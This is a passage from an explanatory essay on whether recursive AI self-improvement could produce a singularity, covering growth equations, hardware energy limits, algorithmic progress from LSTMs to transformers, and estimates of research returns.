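In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) examined how much the assumption of regular doublings mattered. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing speed. He was thinking of independent constant-factor speedups, such as an algorithm that needs half the computation or a circuit technology that fits twice as many gates into the same space. He then called this first assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete.

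To his surprise, the equations still produced a singularity under much weaker assumptions. If computers produce the knowledge, computing power need only grow with the square of knowledge. Growth slows to an exponential only when computing power is proportional to knowledge. In a 1999 mailing-list exchange about the equations, Hal Finney objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating more computers and people.

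Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found a narrow range of growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach a singularity, as growth with any E above 1 does. For example, if x grows at the rate x(1 + log x), it grows as an exponential of an exponential but stays finite at every date.

Ord restates the threshold in terms of generations of machines. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design its successor. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the design times are 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 3.3 years. This total is smaller than with regular doublings, because squaring gives faster machines than doubling until the seventh generation. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the design times have no finite sum, as with Ord's cycle times of 1/n, so there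 is no singularity. The exact threshold is slightly higher than n, at n log(n) log(log(n)) and so on.

Machines therefore have to keep getting faster without limit, though their speed doesn't have to double every time. No chip with a maximum speed can keep improving this way.

### Using computers and running on them

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky considered whether Moore's Law is already a self-improvement feedback loop, since chip engineers use computers. He imagined Intel's engineers in 2008 working with computers from 1998 or 2018, and guessed that the doubling time for chips would be 19 or 17 months, respectively, instead of 18. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that a cluster of old computers could do it, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder. He didn't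 work at Intel, and neither he nor the commenter offered measurements.

He then imagined that the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed, with robots and sensors that sped up at the same rate. The first doubling would take 18 months, the next would take 9, and the series would end after three years. Chips from six doublings ahead would make these engineers' progress 64 times as fast.

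Such engineers could also get past a temporary obstacle quickly. Suppose they needed ten years of their own time to make a breakthrough, and chips didn't improve until they made it. At 64 times human speed, those ten years would pass in eight weeks. But thinking faster wouldn't get them past a permanent limit.

### The energy limit of a conventional chip

Conventional chips are built from CMOS transistors, which represent information by storing and releasing electric charge. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many calculations such a chip could ever do per joule of energy. They found two costs that matter, switching the transistors and charging the wires between them:

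energy per calculation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (C × L × N × V²)

Here C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, which is the charge it stores per volt. L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged per calculation, and V is the voltage.

A transistor needs an energy barrier high enough to stop heat from randomly flipping it. The minimum energy per switch is therefore roughly 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes at least about 30 switches, and perhaps 3,000 on a chip with more control circuitry.

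Wires are harder to improve. Making them thinner raises their resistance more than it reduces their capacitance, so signals take longer to travel. Their capacitance per metre barely changed between 2007 and 2022. Halving the voltage would cut the energy the wires use to a quarter, but at very low voltages transistors don't switch off properly, and the leaking current cancels the saving. Chips run at about 0.7 volts, and Ho and colleagues put the practical minimum between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. *Solid-state transcapacitor, a new gain element for logic, memory and interconnects* (2026) similarly predicts that conventional transistors will, at best, get denser with only limited reductions in voltage and charge.

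Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that chips could become 207 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the true figure could easily be 40 or 1,000. Two 2025 analyses, one by Forethought and one by the economic model GATE's developers, still rely on this estimate.

A factor of 207 is small compared with past progress. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the energy needed for one operation has fallen more than a trillionfold since the 1940s. Since 2000, efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, the remaining gains would run out in about 21 years.

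The 207x figure compares chips at the same numerical precision, so shorter number formats could add to it. In a report from the National Academies, Bill Dally of Nvidia attributes the past decade's gains in AI chips to the shortening of these formats from 32 bits to 4, rather than to smaller transistors. But a number needs at least one bit, so designers can halve the format only twice more.

### Seven doublings and a stop

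Suppose the machine researchers in the four-year series speed up in proportion to the efficiency of their chips, and that this efficiency can rise by a factor of 200, or 7.6 doublings.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Years elapsed | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2.00 | 2x |
| 2 | 1 year | 3.00 | 4x |
| 3 | 6 months | 3.50 | 8x |
| 4 | 3 months | 3.75 | 16x |
| 5 | 46 days | 3.88 | 32x |
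| 6 | 23 days | 3.94 | 64x |
| 7 | 11 days | 3.97 | 128x |

An eighth doubling would take six days, but the chips reach their limit partway through it. Anyone watching at year 3.9 would have seen five doublings, each taking half as long as the one before, and no sign of a slowdown. Progress would stop within about a week after the seventh doubling, just before the predicted singularity.

The size of the ceiling hardly affects when the process ends. It ends about five weeks before year 4 with a ceiling of 40x, about a day and a half before with 1,000x, and two minutes before with a millionfold ceiling. A bounded loop can therefore look explosive until almost the end, and its growth curve gives little indication of where the ceiling is.

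The loop stops accelerating at the ceiling, but the machine researchers would still be working 200 times as fast as at the start. The example exaggerates the effect of efficiency, though. With a fixed power supply, a data centre with chips 200 times as efficient could do 200 times as many calculations, but this would mostly let more researchers work at once rather than make each one think 200 times as fast.

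People have been wrong about such ceilings before. Leitl (1996) answered Yudkowsky's mailing-list argument by saying that computing was already in its "saturation zone". He expected chips to reach the limits of photolithography, which uses light to print circuits, and then stop improving until nanotechnology arrived. Chips kept improving for decades. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* repeats a joke that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's Law doubles every two years. A later post, *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, notes that the industry's roadmap had delayed one target for denser circuits from 2028 to 2033. It leaves open whether progress had reached a plateau or engineers had kept finding easier ways to improve chips.

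### Landauer's limit and reversible computing

Technologies other than conventional transistors have a much higher ceiling on energy efficiency. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that an 8-bit calculation erases about ten bits. Landauer's limit would then allow about 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule, about three million times today's figure of roughly 10¹³. Ordinary logic probably can't reach that efficiency, because a circuit operating so close to the limit would make too many errors. Ho and colleagues estimate that storing a bit reliably probably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy as Landauer's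 limit.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. An AND gate turns two bits into one, so its output doesn't always reveal its inputs. A gate that keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs erases nothing, so the limit sets no minimum energy for it. The limit also doesn't cap how fast a chip can run, how many chips people can make, or how far a better algorithm can reduce the number of calculations.

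Reversible computing would exploit this by preserving information and recovering the energy stored in a circuit instead of losing it as heat. Ho and colleagues exclude it from their estimate because it would require substantially redesigning the hardware. The blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* adds that error correction would be harder and that no circuit can be perfectly reversible. Circuits also recover more energy when they switch slowly, so reversible chips might do more calculations per joule but take longer over each one.

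If engineers did make reversible chips practical, those chips could exceed the limits of conventional ones, much as transistors exceeded the limits of vacuum tubes. Solomonoff's exponential growth depended on such replacements, which repeated improvements to the same device could not have produced.

### Factories and rising research effort

No matter how quickly chips are designed, they still have to be manufactured. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that fitting new technology into existing factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years.

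Suppose design takes 18 months of the first two-year doubling, manufacturing takes the other six, and only design gets faster. Seven doublings then take about 6.5 years instead of 3.97, and no doubling can take less than six months. By Ord's theorem, a singularity would be impossible even if chips had no energy limit.

AI could shorten manufacturing times too. Forethought points out that fruit flies can double their numbers, brains included, in days, so computing hardware is already produced quickly in nature. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and general-purpose chips might take longer to make.

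Each doubling of chip density has also taken more research than the last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that keeping up Moore's Law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over roughly 20 doublings, that is about 15 percent more research per doubling. Forethought estimates that each doubling of resources for hardware research has produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar, which also works out to about 15 percent.

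Rising research effort slows the four-year series only a little. If each doubling makes researchers twice as fast but the next one requires 15 percent more work, each doubling takes 57.5 percent as long as the one before, instead of 50 percent. The singularity then moves from year 4 to about year 4.7. Rising effort would end the acceleration only if each doubling took at least twice as much research as the last.

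The historical figures probably overstate what AI researchers could achieve by thinking alone, since Moore's Law also depended on growing amounts of capital. Forethought expects a lower return when only the thinking increases, and a falling return as chips near their physical limits. Even so, it estimates about a 65 percent chance that a loop in chip technology could initially accelerate by itself, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

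### More chips instead of better ones

A limit on calculations per joule doesn't limit how many chips people can build. In what Forethought calls the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build factories that make chips to run more AI systems and robots. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, as long as materials don't run short. This loop could grow exponentially without new discoveries, and its growth rate would rise if the robots also got better.

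Energy would eventually limit production, but that limit is far away. Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. It thinks this share could rise a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by about 3,000. Together, these increases would give chips about 300,000 times as much energy. Capturing the sun's entire output would multiply that by another billion.

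Chips could also become much cheaper. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and that the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000, so hardware was most of the cost. *GATE* (2025) assumes that a dollar could eventually buy 100,000 times as much computation a year, even though it uses Ho and colleagues' energy limit. That figure also depends on electricity costing about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the price in Ho and colleagues' calculation. AI companies can also use their revenue to buy more chips, even if chips stop improving.

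More chips let more AI researchers work in parallel, but they don't make any single researcher faster. Yudkowsky doubted that 10,000 researchers could do in one year what 100 could do in a century, because some discoveries can't be made until earlier ones have been.

Forethought expects AI to automate chip production last, because making chips requires physical work throughout the supply chain and has the longest delays. In one of its scenarios, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, and then progress slows. Better chips and new factories later restart the acceleration, gradually at first because of the delays, until growth becomes extremely fast. In that case, the end of one acceleration would not rule out another.

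## From recurrent networks to transformers

A faster chip speeds up large and small tasks by about the same factor, but some better methods have an advantage that grows with the size of the task. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. It splits each matrix into four blocks and needs seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. Each block multiplication can be done the same way, using smaller and smaller blocks, so every doubling of n increases the advantage by another factor of 8/7.

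Ignoring overheads, Strassen's method is about 3.8x faster at n = 1,000 and 14x faster at n = 1,000,000, and the speedup has no upper limit as the matrices grow. For small matrices, the extra additions can make Strassen's method slower. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, warns that the usual notation for comparing algorithms hides constant factors of this kind. He also calls an improvement "trivial" if the old and new algorithms belong to the same complexity class, a broad category of difficulty. Strassen's discovery is trivial by that standard, but its speedup keeps growing as long as the matrices do, which is what matters for a feedback loop.

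### LSTMs and transformers

Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time and carry information forward in a memory of fixed size. The most successful kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory). A transformer instead uses attention, which gives each step of the calculation direct access to every earlier token.

Anson Ho and others estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which changes were responsible. They first ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time, and measured how much more computation a small transformer then needed to reach the same loss. Most components improved efficiency by less than 2x. Multiplying the separate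 gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, would give 21.7x, but the changes together gave only 7.9x. Even improvements to the same piece of work may not multiply in full, perhaps because two of them remove the same inefficiency.

They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Loss can't fall to zero, since nobody can predict text perfectly, so they took 1.9 as the unavoidable part and fitted a curve to the rest:

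transformer: avoidable loss = 86.2 × F^(−0.093)

LSTM: avoidable loss = 39.7 × F^(−0.067)

Here F is the number of calculations used in training. The exponents differ only slightly, but halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times as much computation for a transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 18-fold with each halving. In the experiments, this advantage was 7.9x at an avoidable loss of 3.4 and 29x at 2.5. Based on the curves, it was about 77x for the training budgets of 2017.

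Unlike the switch from recurrent networks, improvements to the transformer since 2017 appear to have barely changed the exponent. A transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so the newer components improved efficiency by roughly the same factor at every scale. Changing the optimizer also had little effect on the exponent.

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other change whose value grew with scale, a new rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Under the rule that Jared Kaplan and others published in 2020, a tenfold budget meant a model about 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increased both about equally. The two rules diverge further as budgets grow, so following the wrong one wastes more compute.

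The table breaks down the estimated gains at 2023 budgets. Because the gains multiply, the last column gives each one's share of the total doublings.

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7x | 1.9 | 16% |
| Changes worth the same at every scale | 2.6x | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 11.7 | 100% |

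The 2.6x includes a 2x gain, taken from other research, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Even this gain may depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with the training budget. Their estimates of its size differ, with 7x for 10²² calculations in one study and 20x for 10²⁰ in the other.

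The total is much less certain than the shares because it depends on extending the curves to budgets more than 10,000 times as large as those in the experiments. With the measured loss at 10¹⁶ calculations held fixed, the total would be 485x if the gap between the exponents were 25 percent smaller and 35,860x if it were 25 percent larger. In both cases, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total. The comparison could also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have done little such work on LSTMs. The balance of size and data comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and nobody knows how many developers followed the 2020 rule.

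These experiments don't include better training data, which may account for much of the remaining 6.5x between 3,360x and 22,000x. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with combinations of the public training recipes and text collections of 2019 to 2025. Measured by benchmark scores, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over that period, while better recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. All the recipes were for transformers, so the result doesn't conflict with the 352x gain from replacing LSTMs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that much of the measured progress may come from better data and a handful of scale-dependent changes.

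Patel and Han think research on models still mattered, mainly because it made large training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. They also point out that most of the text collections are selected from the same scrape of the web, and that selecting from a fixed stock can help only so much. Better filtering therefore resembles a bounded speedup. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, sees signs that changes to architecture and optimizers, including Muon, have recently begun to contribute more than they did between 2022 and 2024.

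### The same gain on a fixed budget

If the matrices stay at n = 1,000, the speedup from Strassen's method stays at 3.8x. A transformer's advantage over an LSTM is likewise fixed at any given training budget. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a budget of 10¹⁶ calculations, all the algorithmic progress they studied could amount to only about 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's Law would have added over ten years.

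A growing budget can therefore look like a stream of inventions. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts design every year with more computation. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM appears to grow by about 63 percent a year, even though nobody has invented anything after the first year. Its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer doesn't grow at all, because that advantage is estimated to be a constant 2x. The budgets of notable models have grown by about 4.1x a year, but a loop with no growth in outside inputs would not have this budget growth to help it.

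Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this dependence in an appendix. Forecasters usually assume that C = A × T, where C is the capability of an AI system and T is the computing power used to train it. The alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means whichever of A and T is smaller. Better algorithms then help only while there is enough computing power to make use of them.

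| A | T | C if C = A × T | C if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

With T fixed, capability stalls at T². Once A exceeds T, better algorithms no longer produce AI systems that are better at helping with research, and the feedback strength E loses all of that help's contribution. Doubling T quadruples the limit, so more computing power would let progress resume. The real relationship is unlikely to be this abrupt. On the fitted curves, a transformer still has a large advantage at a fixed budget, but that advantage stops growing.

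Cunningham and colleagues object to their own example that researchers may have found methods that suit large budgets because their budgets were growing. Laboratories had little reason to look for methods that made ever better use of a small training run, although academics with few chips have done so to some extent. If computing power stopped growing, or if an AI system had to improve itself on fixed hardware, research might turn to such methods, but nobody knows how much improvement it would yield.

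A fixed budget also makes some methods harder to discover. The two fitted curves cross at around 10¹³ calculations. If the curves held that far below the range of the experiments, a researcher with a smaller budget would have found the LSTM better and might have abandoned the transformer. Forethought argues that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM today, so researchers with more computing power need less judgement.

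Forethought thinks scale-dependence could make rapid progress on fixed hardware either less or more likely. It could be less likely because past progress at a fixed computing budget was slower than the headline estimates. But each larger budget may make new methods worth using, and researchers can't tell how many from earlier budgets. If a self-improvement loop began after another large increase in computing power, there might be many new methods to find, even if computing power then stopped growing.

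### What an unending stream requires

A list of capped speedups has a finite total because of what is on the list. An open-ended stream of new learning methods need not converge, provided that three things are true on the hardware available:

- There is no last method. However many researchers have found, another one exists that improves on them.
- The gains don't shrink too fast. If method number i raises A by a fraction gᵢ, the sum of these fractions must be infinite, by the same test as for endless lists of speedups.
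- The discovery times don't grow too fast compared with the gains.

The first two conditions are enough for A to pass every level eventually, if each method takes a finite time to find. The third determines how fast it does so. In this table, A starts at 1.

| Gain from each method | Years to find each | A after 10 years | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | 1, 1, 1, ... | 2.38 | A never exceeds about 2.38 |
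| 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... | 1, 1, 1, ... | 11 | No limit, but growth fades |
| A doubles | 1, 2, 4, ... | 8 | No limit, but growth fades |
| A doubles | 1, 1, 1, ... | 1,024 | Steady growth |
| A doubles | 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... | more than 2^12,000 | Acceleration without a singularity |
| A doubles | 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... | no finite value | Singularity after 2 years |

Self-sustaining acceleration requires the number of doublings per year to keep rising. This is hard because somebody has to test each method, and a test takes at least part of a research cycle. Once research cycles can't get any shorter, each cycle must yield more discoveries than the last, or bigger ones.

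Saying that a stream of improvements "need not converge" is much weaker than saying it "will not converge". One possible stream without a limit, such as the yearly doublings in the table, is enough to show that convergence isn't inevitable, but not to show which row real research follows. Eurisko could change its own methods and still ran out of useful changes. The history of language models doesn't settle the question either, because two large scale-dependent changes in eleven years are too few to show whether such changes are getting smaller or rarer.

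### The case that the stream is finite

Taken literally, A cannot grow forever, because no method can need less than one calculation. A computer with fixed memory can also hold only a finite number of different programs, so a sequence in which each program is better than the last must end. Improvements can therefore continue forever only if the tasks keep getting harder and the computers keep getting bigger.

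Yampolskiy adds that some tasks run out of room for improvement. Computer scientists have solved checkers, so extra intelligence could not produce a better player than one that already plays perfectly. Other problems have no general solution, and physics limits how much computation a given amount of matter can do. He leaves open whether intelligence has an upper limit. If it does, he expects different self-improving systems to converge on much the same design. If it doesn't, they may never converge.

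Two of the more formal arguments he reports are less convincing. According to one, a program that can't solve a problem can't rewrite itself into one that can, because the rewriting would count as part of its solution, and so it could have solved the problem all along. This relabels the improvement without ruling it out, since a system that needs a year of redesign before it can solve a problem is still worse than a successor that can solve it at once.

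The other argument, from Matt Mahoney, limits how much a self-improving program can learn. The first program and the number n are enough to specify the nth program in the series. Since n has only about log n digits, the nth program can contain very little information that the first did not. The proof applies to a program that receives no outside information, whereas AI laboratories run experiments and collect new data.

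Physics and memory do impose limits, but those limits could be extremely far away, so they don't show that the next ten or hundred learning methods will be hard to find. A kernel's maximum speed is different in practice because engineers can calculate it today, and they often find that they have already reached more than half of it.

### Can AI find new learning methods?

AI systems have already improved learning methods where a program can score the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list several cases in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In one, a team of agents improved a method for training a strong model on a weaker model's answers, and reportedly did better than people who had limited time. The Darwin Gödel Machine builds an archive of coding agents that modify their own code, and keeps modified versions according to their scores on programming tests, though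 parts of the search process stay fixed. MLS-Bench is a set of tasks in which agents devise improvements to known learning algorithms, and it compares their results with those of human experts.

OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI didn't mention this contribution in the 81-page document it published about the models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work was new.

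These successes all involve a fixed score that an agent can try to raise. To test research without such a score, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One concerned personas and the other TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for model use, further credits for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

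The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The papers scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, which was not their main weakness. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, then ruled them out after testing them on small, handmade or synthetic datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They spent less than half of the money for the model. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats to the paper instead of redesigning the experiments.

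A researcher needs persistence, because a promising learning method may perform badly until someone finds the right settings for it. Even people can struggle to compare methods fairly. Gundlach and colleagues report that they could hardly get a transformer to train with an older optimizer at larger batch sizes, although other researchers have found that, with the right settings, the optimizer performs almost as well as its replacement. An agent that drops an idea after one weak result would miss such methods.

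Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. They had also spent months on the same questions and might have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the results don't depend on one company's model. AI has done better in anonymous peer review. For example, one of three papers submitted to a workshop scored above the acceptance threshold. But when NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models, which may do better.

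Neither question required inventing a replacement for the transformer, and most human researchers never make a discovery of that kind. Failure on two ordinary projects is therefore stronger evidence about whether agents can take over everyday research than about whether they will ever make a rare, large discovery. For such a discovery, a laboratory could run thousands of agents and need only one to succeed, provided it could recognize the success.

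Recognizing success is also the main difficulty in the 1,250 papers covered by *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. The survey finds that self-improvement is strongest where a formal checker can verify the result and weakest where a system judges its own work. Choosing what to research is hardest to check, and people still do most of it. Improving training data may be easier for AI. Patel and Han cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that an automated researcher could have found many past data improvements by training models on different selections of text and comparing the models.

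### Narrow and broad capability

AI could become very good at improving its own algorithms without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps an AI system find better algorithms, from broad capability, which determines its value in the wider economy. The feedback loop depends only on narrow capability, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while broad capability grew at a steady or falling rate.

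Let h be the percentage change in the effect of A on broad capability when A rises by 1 percent. Algorithmic efficiency accelerates if E is above 1, but broad capability accelerates only if

E + h > 1

If E is 1.2 and h is −0.3, the sum is 0.9. Algorithms improve at a rising percentage rate, but each improvement adds so much less to broad capability that broad capability grows more and more slowly. This might happen if better algorithms were enough to make AI superhuman at optimization, while other skills depended on hard-to-collect data. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this division is a simplification, because mathematics and programming are also easy to check and would probably improve along with AI research.

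The same distinction applies within AI research. Narrow skill may be enough to tune an optimizer or choose better training text, but not to find a method that lets models learn efficiently in unfamiliar situations. A loop running on narrow skill would then produce only a growth spurt, unless one of its improvements had wider effects. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that, while trying only to raise its benchmark scores, finds an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning while people use it. Such an algorithm could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress, including in research.

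## Efficiency gains that pay for more AI researchers

In the imaginary laboratory, speedups only shorten the research cycle. But when AI systems do the research on the laboratory's chips, halving the computation each system needs lets the same chips run twice as many. The extra researchers find further improvements, so the workforce keeps growing without any new chips.

This is the most serious objection to the claim about constant-factor speedups, because it means every efficiency gain affects the search for better methods. The AI workforce could also be very large. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, estimates that the computing power needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and probably many millions within a few years. But the first AI researchers might think inefficiently.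 If each needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second of thought, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

### Jones's equation with AI researchers

Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. In a toy example from Forethought, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows. If the work instead grows by only 50% each time, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

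In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for technological progress that includes both effects:

dA/dt = δL^a A^(1−b)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant that sets how productive each one is. The exponent a is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent b is above 0, and is higher the faster ideas get harder to find. If L stays fixed, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−b), so it falls as A rises. Keeping that rate steady therefore requires a growing number of researchers.

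When AI does the research, better algorithms supply them. If C is the laboratory's fixed stock of computing power, then L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^a A^(1−b) = δC^a A^(1+a−b)

Since δC^a is constant, this is again the equation dA/dt = kA^E, with E = 1 + a − b. The loop accelerates if a is greater than b.

Economists usually describe the same condition with the return to research, r, which is how many times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's equation, r = a/b. Growth stays steady only if L^a and A^b rise by the same factor. When L doubles, L^a rises by a factor of 2^a, so A has to double a/b times to keep up. E is above 1 exactly when r is above 1, but the two are different quantities:

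| a | b | r | E | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.35 times |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 0.97 times |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.87 times |
| 1 | 0.33 | 3 | 1.67 | 0.63 times |

The last two rows have the same r, but the loop accelerates much faster when researchers can work in parallel without much duplication. In the first row the loop eventually fades, but Forethought calculates that if the first doubling took a month, efficiency would still rise about 30-fold in a little under a year.

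The equation describes growth in the amount of AI labour, because A measures efficiency. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Higher output could also pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic feedback with feedback between research fields. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. That loop involves much more than one laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, so it can continue even if a loop based on software alone cannot.

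### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r from what human effort has achieved, before AI takes over the research. One method, according to the survey *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), is to divide the growth rate of a field's output by the growth rate of its research inputs. Forethought collects Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best way to allocate resources), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for learning by trial and error from limited data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

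Image recognition is the most relevant of these to today's AI, but its estimated r ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data fit both a fading loop and an accelerating one. Forethought also makes a rough estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, because their efficiency on large problems typically rose by 28 percent a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year. If research effort actually grew by 14 percent a year, r would be 2.

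A general weakness of these estimates is how they measure research effort. Epoch AI counted the researchers in each field, which misses changes in their ability. Research budgets and full-time staff counts are common alternatives, but *Estimating Idea Production* warns that choosing between such measures is difficult.

The image-recognition estimate is also slightly mismatched to the loop, because it concerns the computation needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the computation needed to run one. The evidence on AI software comes from a period when computing power was growing quickly. If larger experiments made many of the discoveries possible, the ratio overstates the researchers' contribution, because some of the progress came from the extra chips. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop that runs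 on fixed hardware.

In August 2025, Forethought published a more detailed model, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which corrects the image-recognition estimate step by step:

| Correction | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other methods improve AI after its main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
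| Researchers have no new scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Improvements are harder to find by the time AI takes over | 1.2 |

Some of these corrections are little more than guesses, and the first can decide the answer. It doubles r because small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Without it, the same calculation would give an r of about 0.6. Forethought treats any value from 0.4 to 3.6 as possible and gives acceleration a probability of about 60 percent. Its separate estimate, which counts only savings in running AI and leaves out gains in capability, gives an r of about 1 to 2.

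Even a reliable estimate above 1 might not be enough. Jones's equation assumes that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. In his example, no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for the results of others.

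Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which rises as people or AI systems find better ways to divide and combine the work. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual conclusion holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion, though an r below 1 still rules one out on fixed inputs. AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share all their records, but Trammell expects this to raise the limit once rather than remove it.

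### A ceiling that is far away

Suppose that E is 1.2, as in the earlier example that reaches a singularity at year 5. The growth equation then has the solution

A = 1/(1 − t/5)^5

with t in years. A reaches 1,000 after 3.7 years and 10 billion after 4.95 years, 18 days before the singularity. If 10 billion is the most that software can ever gain, the loop stops there. By then it is growing at a hundred times its initial percentage rate.

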